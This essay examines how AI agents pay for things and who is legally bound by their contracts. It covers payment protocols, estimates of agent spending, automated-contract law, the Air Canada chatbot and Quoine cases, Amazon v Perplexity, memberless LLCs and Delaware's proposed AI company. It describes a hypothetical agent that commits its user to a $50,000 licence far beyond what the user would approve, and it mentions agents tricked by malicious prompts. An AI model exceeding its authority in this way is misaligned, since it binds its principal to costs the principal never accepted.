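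Visa and Mastercard are adapting payment cards for agents. Visa's scheme gives an agent a substitute card number, with spending controls and checks on who is using it. Mastercard worked with Google on a standard called Verifiable Intent. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the standard as keeping a tamper-proof log of the agent actions that a user authorized. An agent using a debit card spends the cardholder's deposit, while one using a credit card spends money that the bank lends and the cardholder must repay.

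Ant International's Account for Agent, from September 2026, comes closest to an account of the agent's own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account that an AI agent can hold. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity, and the business can step in. Agents can pay each other as little as $0.000001. Despite the article's title, the business grants the permissions and owns the money. Ant also promises to cover all losses when a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction. This moves the loss from the business to Ant, and the agent still bears none of it.

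| Arrangement | What lets the agent spend | Who owns the money before the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| x402 with a funded wallet | Access to the wallet's key | The person or firm that funded the wallet |
| AP2 mandate | Limits that the user signed | The user, or the lender if the user pays by credit card |
| MPP session | A limit set when the session opens | The person or firm behind the wallet or card |
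| Visa and Mastercard schemes | A substitute card number with controls | The cardholder, or the lender for credit |
| Account for Agent | Permissions on a business account | The business |

### The fee on a one-cent purchase

These systems serve two markets, which are separate mostly because of fees. Visa calls them "macro commerce", in which an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for someone, and "micro commerce", in which one program pays another for data or a small amount of computing.

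A card payment carries a fixed fee of at least 30 cents, according to the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026). That is less than 0.2% of the price of the $180 ticket, but if the report seller made 1,000 one-cent purchases by card, the fees would come to $300 for $10 of data. Merchants usually pay the card fee, so the data provider would lose 29 cents on every sale. Settlement on the newer blockchains costs a fraction of a cent. At a tenth of a cent each, the same 1,000 payments would cost $1.

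Cards can handle tiny purchases if the seller combines them into one bill. A single $10 bill at the end of the month costs 30 cents in fees, and cloud companies have charged this way for years. But the buyer then needs an account with each seller, which is a small burden for an agent that queries one provider 1,000 times. An agent that buys once from each of 1,000 providers would need 1,000 accounts.

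Having a person approve each payment also costs money. CryptoSlate assumes that confirming a payment takes 5 to 15 seconds and values the time at $25 an hour, which gives 3 to 10 cents per confirmation. Approving the payments for the 1,000 copper prices by hand would therefore take about one and a half to four hours and cost $35 to $104. Lower blockchain fees don't reduce this cost. To avoid it, somebody has to give permission once for many payments, through an MPP session, an AP2 mandate or a wallet allowance.

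Visa expects agents to use cards for large purchases and stablecoins for tiny ones, according to The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026). Visa benefits if large purchases stay on cards, but the arithmetic supports its forecast.

### How much AI agents spend

Anyone can inspect x402 payments, because they settle on public blockchains. Several companies have added them up, with very different results. Visa and the analytics firm Artemis published a count in July 2026 that excludes payments they identified as tests or wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to inflate activity. TFTC reports a Coinbase count from around April. OpenZeppelin cites a count by the investment firm Keyrock that covers AI agents' blockchain payments generally. Hodge's count includes x402 payments on three blockchains.

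| Count | Period | Payments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis, x402 | May 2025 to April 21, 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Visa and Artemis, MPP | Mid-March to April 21, 2026 | About 115,000 | About $25,000 | 22 cents |
| Coinbase, x402 | To about April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 30 cents |
| Keyrock, blockchain payments | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
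| Hodge, x402 before screening | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

Visa's summary puts the average payment at a fraction of a cent on both x402 and MPP, but its own totals give a higher average. Forkast also calculates an average of 22 cents for MPP. Perhaps Visa meant the typical payment, since a few large payments can raise the average far above it. Spending is concentrated. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a higher total from the same two companies and attributes about 90% of it to roughly 4,000 wallets.

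Conflicting payment counts are another reason to doubt the 14-cent average. CryptoSlate reports monthly x402 figures from Artemis, also adjusted, with 4.85 million payments in the busiest month. Twelve months at that peak would total 58 million, a little over half of the 109.6 million in Visa's summary. The two counts can't have used the same filter, so an average that divides one total by another shouldn't be given much weight.

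Filters matter this much because fake payments are cheap. Someone with two wallets can send the same cent back and forth 1,000 times and lose only the network fees. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of x402 payments can't measure adoption, because anyone with a stake in the number can easily inflate it.

Even genuine purchases may not come from AI agents. The payment company Circle notes that a buyer using the x402 payment protocol can be an app operated by a person, an AI agent or any other program. A script that buys weather data every hour leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent that decided it needed a forecast.

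Hodge tries to identify which payments come from AI agents. Hodge first removes wallets that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cuts the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million. A loose test then counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. A strict test also requires the pattern to last for months and the payer to either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining total passes, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in well over a year.

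These tests could easily miss real agents. Hodge assumes that an agent shops around, but acknowledges that one built for a single job might pay the same provider the same price every time. Still, Hodge estimates that agents move only $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026, while the imaginary report seller spends $6,000 a month on compute alone.

Newer figures suggest steadier use but don't show how much of it comes from AI agents. In an October 2026 analysis reported by Grigera Naón, the blockchain data firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. In late 2025, the median new wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before paying for anything, but a year later the median wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received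 another deposit within 30 days, compared with 71% a year earlier. People who keep adding money to a wallet are probably using it, though the payments could still come from a script rather than an AI agent.

Dollar volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate. Hodge attributes much of the late-2025 activity to speculation, including what looked like the creation of joke cryptocurrencies, so part of the decline may not reflect less agent commerce.

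All these counts leave out purchases that agents make with ordinary cards, which don't appear on a public blockchain. That market could be much larger in dollars, since one flight costs as much as tens of thousands of data queries. It has also had setbacks. According to Clifford Chance's notes, OpenAI withdrew its pilot of instant checkout inside ChatGPT.

### Permission to spend, or a balance to spend from

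PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that companies should give their agents authority to spend money instead of assuming the agents need money of their own. The company would keep its cash in one place and decide which agent may pay whom, for what and how much. The choice of card, bank transfer or stablecoin for each payment is a minor detail.

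The case for a central account is strongest for a firm with many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents may each spend up to $200 a day but usually spend $5. Funding every wallet to its limit ties up $200,000 to support $5,000 of purchases. If the agents draw on a central account instead, money leaves the firm only when they spend it, and the treasurer can cut off any agent without first recovering unspent money from its wallet.

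A developer could reply that permission is useful only if the seller or its bank can check it. A stranger selling data for one cent has no reason to examine a firm's internal rules, but can see whether a signed transfer from a funded wallet has settled. According to the roundtable notes, banks would need redesigned systems and clearer regulation before customers could authorize agents to spend digital versions of bank deposits. A small balance is also a crude but reliable limit. A wallet containing $20 can't lose more than $20, even if a thief gets the key, while the safety of permission to draw on the main account depends on the software that enforces it.

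The reply justifies giving an agent a separate balance for small purchases from strangers, but the agent doesn't need to own anything. A firm could easily top up small wallets from a central account under fixed rules.

The choice matters more once an agent earns money as well as spending it. Suppose the consultant lets the report seller spend $7,000 a month from an ordinary account and has customers pay into the same account. The agent can still spend only $7,000 a month, however well the reports sell. If customers instead pay into a wallet that the agent can spend from freely, the amount available to it grows by the $3,000 surplus every month. After a year, the agent could spend $36,000 that the consultant never decided to give it, unless the consultant had set a limit or moved the money out.

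## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract

An agent that can accept terms may commit its user to paying far more than the agent's wallet holds. Suppose the report seller agrees to a subscription that bills at the end of the year. When the invoice arrives, somebody has to owe the money, and the agent can't because it isn't a legal person.

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and an exchange in which each side gives or promises something. The terms must be definite enough for a court to enforce, and the parties must be legal persons with the capacity to agree, which small children lack. Nobody has to be thinking about the deal when it is made. Courts mostly ask what one side's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person on the other side to believe. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 English case about a garage's automatic ticket machine, Lord Denning reasoned that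 the owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. The owner had already decided to make such deals, so the machine didn't need to be a party to them.

The owner of a ticket machine chooses the ticket price, but a consultant who sends an AI agent to find data may not learn the seller, the price or the terms until after the agent has made the contract.

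### The rules on automated contracts

US lawmakers dealt with a milder version of this problem in the 1990s. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, protects contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

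The main rule is in Section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), under which two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the order. Ohio's version, which appears in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, adds that ordinary law determines the contract's terms. A contract can therefore be formed without human review, but the usual rules on fraud, mistake and unfair terms still apply.

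Section 9 determines who owes the obligation. An electronic signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove in any way. In their comments, the drafters treat the program as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. A court would probably reject a user's argument that an agent built on a language model falls outside that definition, since it depends on whether a person reviewed the action, not on how clever the program is.

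Section 10 gives some relief for errors, mainly to people dealing with someone else's program. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 can undo the order if the shop's software offered no chance to correct it and the shopper reports the error promptly, deals with the goods properly and hasn't benefited from them. The consultant whose own agent makes the same mistake doesn't have this right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

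The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. The rules cover AI and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024), but they have no force until a country enacts them. Like section 14, Article 5 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 is more explicit than the American act about attribution. It lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

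An optional article 8 limits this. The other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a malfunction makes the report seller offer $5,000 for a copper price that the provider lists at one cent. The provider would have to know that something had gone wrong, so it couldn't hold the consultant to the offer.

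### What the law loses without a legal agent

Neither set of rules makes software a legal agent, despite the phrase "electronic agent", because a legal agent has to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law by the American Law Institute, classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, its user faces the same consequences as with any other instrument.

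Treating an AI agent as a tool is harsher on the user than agency law would be, because a court doesn't ask whether a tool had authority. When a human buyer signs for an employer, a court can ask whether the buyer had authority. Actual authority depends on what the buyer could reasonably understand the employer to want. Apparent authority depends on what the employer led the seller to believe. An employer who gave neither kind usually owes nothing, unless they later ratify the deal, for instance by knowingly keeping the goods.

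The user also loses the duty of loyalty that a human agent would owe. An employee who takes a secret commission from a supplier while buying for an employer breaches a duty to the employer, who can recover the money. If a shopping agent steers its user towards a favored marketplace, the software has breached no duty, and the user must look for a claim against the company that built or runs it. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI Agent Act would fill part of this gap by making AI agents operate like fiduciaries, who must by law put someone else's interests first. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents.

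If a human signs without authority, the seller can normally sue them for the resulting loss. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, points out that nobody can sue an AI system when a deal it entered collapses, and concludes that a court must find a human or a company behind every action.

Finding that person may be harder outside contract law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who sends unsupervised AI agents to do market research. An agent might buy a dataset under a contract or scrape a website in breach of the site's terms. Contract rules attribute the purchase to the founder, but they don't settle who is liable for every other harm the agent causes. If a human employee did the scraping, the founder could be liable for the employee's wrong as well as for any carelessness of their own. Kolt notes that it is difficult to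 hold the founder liable in this way for an autonomous AI agent.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a claim about a careless statement, though the case is often cited as one about AI agents and contracts. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. A chatbot there told him that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Its answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it didn't give bereavement refunds after travel.

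Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 in total and applied for the refund within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words, but the airline still wouldn't pay, because the correct policy was available through the link.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Rivers then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, because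 customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision is valuable because the technology made so little difference. A business that uses software to communicate with customers can't avoid responsibility for the software's mistakes by treating it as a separate party. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though, and Rivers didn't find that the chatbot had rewritten the fare contract.

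### A price 250 times the market

Moffatt, a human, relied on what a program told him. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, programs acted on both sides and no human knew about the trades until they were complete.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there using software that Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had largely designed. The software set its prices from the other orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders to calculate a price, it used a fallback that Boonen had set at 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

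In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some of its systems properly, and the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders stopped working. B2C2's software switched to its fallback price. Quoine's platform then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have fetched about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

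Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had believed they would trade at close to the market price. Under Singapore law, a mistake by one side generally matters only if the other side knew of it or, in some circumstances, should have known. The court therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted when software made the deal.

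Four of the five judges looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's software was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same inputs and could not have knowledge of a mistake. The majority asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, Boonen had known or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and had meant to take advantage. The evidence was that he chose the price of 10 bitcoin to protect B2C2 in abnormal markets. The court upheld the contracts and found that Quoine had broken its own terms by reversing the trades.

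Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that using computers shouldn't let a party keep a windfall that an honest human trader would have recognized as an error.

The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent. The developers who trained the report seller's model have probably never thought about licences for copper data, and the consultant may have written only a short instruction. Neither person's state of mind would reveal much about a price that the agent negotiated by itself. During the argument in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, one of the judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report that Stockopedia carried. Lord Mance's test avoids that question, and UNCITRAL's article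 8 comes fairly close to it by asking what the other side should have known. (A draft law in Delaware takes another route for companies that AI manages, through presumptions about knowledge and intent.)

### The $50,000 licence

Now suppose the consultant tells the report seller to "get good data". The agent finds a provider, negotiates by email and accepts a one-year licence for $50,000, the provider's usual price. The business clears $3,000 a month, so the licence would take almost 17 months of surplus. The account contains $9,000. The consultant would never have agreed, but the provider had no way of knowing that. The provider opens access to the data and sends an invoice.

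| Approach | Who owes the $50,000 | Where the provider can collect |
|---|---|---|
| The software is a tool | The consultant | The consultant's own money |
| Agency rules apply by analogy | Probably nobody | Nowhere |
| A company uses the agent | The company, if the deal binds it | The company's $9,000 |

The first row is the most likely result under present US law. The consultant used the agent to obtain data, and it did so. Paying too much is a bad decision, which the law of mistake doesn't normally excuse. The consultant would have a stronger case if the provider had seen a warning. For example, if the agent had shown the provider a signed mandate with a $200 limit, the provider could hardly claim that it expected the consultant to pay $50,000.

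Under agency rules, a court would first ask what "get good data" authorized. A sensible human assistant at a business earning $3,000 a month would have checked before spending $50,000, so actual authority is doubtful. Apparent authority would depend on how the consultant had dealt with the provider. If the consultant had introduced the agent as the firm's head of purchasing, or had paid similar invoices before, the provider could reasonably have believed that the agent had authority. The agent's own assurance wouldn't be enough. Even without either kind of authority, the consultant could still be bound if they learned of the licence and kept using the data. Otherwise the consultant would owe nothing, and the provider couldn't recover its loss from the agent, although it could have recovered it from a human who had exceeded their authority.

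The outcome would depend heavily on records of what the consultant had approved, which are often missing. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A new open standard would help with evidence of the terms. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) says it records what an agent agreed to before a purchase and stops higher-risk choices until a person approves them. Such a stop would probably have held up the $50,000 licence until the consultant answered.

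If the consultant had set up a company to run the business, the provider's contract would be with the company. A court would still have to decide whether the deal bound it, using one of the other two approaches. If it did, the company would owe $50,000 and could pay $9,000. Limited liability would normally leave the provider with the other $41,000 of the loss, unless the consultant had personally guaranteed the debt or had abused the company, for instance by draining its account to avoid paying. A careful provider would ask for payment in advance. (The agent could owe the money in its own name only if the law made it a person.)

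The tool rule makes sense for small purchases, because the consultant can easily set a limit, while a provider selling data for one cent can't investigate every buyer's instructions. The rule is less convincing at $50,000, because a single email from the provider to the consultant would have prevented the dispute. Agency rules would give the provider a reason to send it.

### Refusing to deal with an agent

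The provider could also refuse to negotiate with AI agents, or insist that a human sign any contract above $10,000. A business can generally choose its customers and terms, within the limits of laws such as those on discrimination and competition. Refusing AI agents is harder to enforce if the agent looks like a human customer, as Amazon found with Perplexity.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the shopper's computer. Its optional assistant can shop on Amazon by taking screenshots, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome. But Perplexity chose not to use a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon detect when a customer had activated the assistant and block it.

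Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect. The court overturned the order on August 4.

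Federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On these facts, the shopper accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and Perplexity didn't, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary shoppers who used Perplexity's browser.

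WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents under the hacking law. The ruling is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, and whether a company with more control over its agent might itself count as entering the site. The case also didn't decide who must pay for a purchase the shopper never wanted.

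Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, as Smith noted. Treating the agent as the shopper's tool may even help it do so, because if the shopper is the one visiting the store, the shopper's promises to Amazon presumably cover visits made through an agent.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to reconsider, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter a great deal because Smith limited the ruling to the facts on record.

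Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Security is a legitimate reason to refuse an agent, but a store that sells its own AI shopping tools also has a commercial reason to keep rivals out.

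Warner's bill would take much of this choice away from the largest platforms. It would require them to admit outside AI agents and to make their own agents loyal to the user, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon* (2026).

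## Companies managed by AI agents

A company can already own the report seller's wallet, sign its contracts and owe its debts. The company is the legal person, and an AI agent that runs it is only its manager. News reports often confuse the company with the agent. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, says a Delaware plan would give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could sign contracts and own property. But under the draft bill, a person or another company would own that entity, choose the AI agent and be able to change its training.

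How much of a company an AI agent may run depends on the type of company. *How to Count AIs* points out that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons (humans). A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Its members, who are the equivalent of a corporation's shareholders, can settle most of its affairs in an operating agreement, a private contract on how the company works. That agreement could let software make the company's decisions.

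### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that US law might already allow a company that no human owns or runs. The method is short:

1. A person files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers the program and some money to the LLC.
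4. The person withdraws as a member, leaving the LLC with its property and its operating agreement.

The consultant could put the report seller and its $9,000 into such a company and resign. The LLC would then own the wallet and keep the $3,000 monthly surplus, and no human would be the residual claimant. The software would gain no legal rights, and some states have banned AI personhood, but this would make little practical difference if nobody else could direct the LLC.

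Step 4 is the doubtful one. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. This rule isn't on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, so Bayern reads it as a default that the departing member can override in the agreement. In a variant of the scheme, two LLCs own each other, so neither ever lacks a member.

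A court could easily disagree. An operating agreement is an agreement of the members, and it isn't clear that it still binds anyone after the last member has left. Legislators presumably adopted the 90-day rule to give heirs time to step in when an owner dies. State laws also differ. Delaware's LLC statute dissolves a company with no members unless someone takes the last member's place, so the argument is weaker in the state where the most companies would want to use it.

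Administrative requirements are another obstacle. GovTech reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, thought an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Bayern's scheme avoids this problem because a human founds the LLC. But a memberless LLC would still have to pay state fees, keep a local representative to receive lawsuits and pass a bank's identity checks.

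Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, worried about the scheme. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argued that states compete for the fees companies pay, so a state that closed the gap would mostly send these companies elsewhere. No reported court case has tested the scheme.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay built on the same gap in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 essay in *Science*. According to Nay's later summary, the essay argues that several states have no law that clearly stops an AI agent from running a company without any human in charge. This is a weaker claim than saying the law allows it. In an article for general readers, Gervais and Nay (2023) argued that AI should have to obey at least all the laws that bind humans.

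Others have tried to build something similar from a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that runs on rules written into blockchain software. Several states already recognize such businesses, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic's idea for an "AI DAO LLC", which would start by producing inventions. The clinic concedes that differences between states make the idea's viability uncertain.

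### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

In June 2026, a Delaware state committee proposed a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would at first allow AICs only in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state relaxes some rules for selected firms and observes the results. AICs could spread quickly because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

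Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC*, published in Fortune. They say that AI agents will trade whether or not the law is ready, and that a legal identity gives an injured party a specific entity to claim against. Both have an interest in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez's office would run the sandbox and Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing it.

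According to Quinn, the bill had not reached the General Assembly by November 19. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects it to be introduced next year. The bill would need the support of three-fifths of each house because it includes a new tax of $1,000 a year for each AIC.

An AIC has one AI manager and exactly one member, who receives its profits. The member can be a human or a Delaware company, but only entities can apply to the sandbox, so the consultant would first have to set up an ordinary LLC and make it the member. During the trial, an AIC can deal only with entities, so it could sell market reports to an investment firm but not to an individual investor. The draft doesn't explain how this rule would apply to employees, such as the report seller's human checker.

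The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software pursuing "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". It conducts the business and is legally an agent of the AIC. A legal agent normally has to be a person, so the draft makes "person" include an AI agent wherever the word refers to the manager. In a dispute over the $50,000 data licence, a court could therefore ask what authority the AI manager had, as it would with a human buyer.

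The AIC is in most respects an ordinary one-owner company managed by an AI agent, and the member keeps a great deal of control. It can change the agent's training, read every record, take out profits and dissolve the company whenever it likes. If the AIC loses its manager, the member has to run the business and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits, but the draft lets only the member start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights.

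It also closes Bayern's gap, because an AIC dissolves when it has no member, and the operating agreement can't change that. One AIC also can't be the member of another. However, no clause expressly forbids an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that is itself the AIC's member, so state officials would have to notice this circular ownership.

**Minimum capital.** The member must put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to keep going, pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. It must also meet two tests based on a minimum amount, which the secretary of state would set later:

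- cash ≥ minimum amount
- total assets > total debts + minimum amount

If the minimum were $25,000 and the AIC owed $7,000, it would need at least $25,000 in cash and more than $32,000 in assets. It couldn't pay out profits if the payment would break any of these conditions.

The manager must log each of its actions in a signed record. The sandbox participant must keep its business records on the test for two years after leaving the sandbox, including everything the AI agent receives as input or creates as output. These records could settle many arguments about what an owner had told an agent to do. The public would see much less, because records that companies submit to the sandbox would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The draft requires the sandbox committee to publish a final report on the program but lets it decide whether to publish test results before then.

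Before dealing with another business, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that its owner has a liability shield, when the test ends, how to complain, and that Delaware doesn't endorse the AIC. A business that goes ahead accepts that Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear any dispute. The warning about the shield may be the most useful disclosure, since a supplier who reads it can ask for payment in advance.

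**Presumed knowledge and intent.** In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore court had to determine what a programmer knew. Under the draft, a court would instead presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If B2C2 had been an AIC whose agent had seen market prices, a court would have presumed that it knew a price 250 times the market rate was a mistake.

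The knowledge presumption is very broad. A model trained on much of the internet could derive an enormous number of facts, including the contents of an obscure patent that played no part in its reasoning about a deal. Nobody treats a human manager as knowing every page they have ever read. An AIC could presumably use its log to argue against the presumption, but the log would mainly show what the agent looked at during the deal, not what it had retained from training.

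The secretary of state could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the rules, committed a crime, gone beyond the approved purpose or acted against public policy. The participant could appeal to a committee with ten voting members, which the secretary chairs, but could not appeal the committee's decision to a court. Applicants must swear that they have the technical ability to shut down their AI agent.

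Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opens, and the act would expire 36 months after becoming law, unless legislators extended it. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into permanent law if the tests go well.

### How much the Delaware shield protects

As with any LLC, the member of an AIC isn't liable for the company's debts just for being the member. The draft adds that, as long as the AIC is adequately capitalized, a creditor can't hold the member liable merely by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or acted as the member's agent.

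The shield doesn't protect a member that used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful" violation of law, and the draft extends "willful" to conduct that the violator should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. If the report seller began trading copper futures, the consultant's LLC would risk liability by ignoring the log. The presumptions about knowledge apply to the AI agent and the AIC, so a creditor would have to show separately what the member knew or should have known.

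The funding duty may matter more than any of these exceptions. Whenever the AIC falls below the capital requirement, the member must add money, and a creditor can enforce that duty on the company's behalf. The owner of an ordinary LLC has no such duty unless they agree to one. If a debt didn't arise from fraud or carelessness, an AIC could therefore protect its owner less than the LLC the consultant could form today.

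The draft is inconsistent on this point, because another clause protects the member from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe failure to capitalize the company as an exception to the member's liability shield, which supports the creditor's reading.

Critics disagree about whether the shield is too weak or too generous. *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, questions whether it would give owners the protection they expect. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, finds it excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee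 of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Much depends on the minimum amount, which is not specified. A low minimum and a narrow reading of the funding duty would make Baker right, while a high minimum and a strict reading would leave owners exposed.

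Supporters say the AIC would make somebody answerable for what AI agents do. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee, argues that agents already make transactions for which nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. This overstates the problem for contracts, since US law already tends to bind whoever uses the software. Moving the report seller into an AIC would put a company between the consultant and the creditors.

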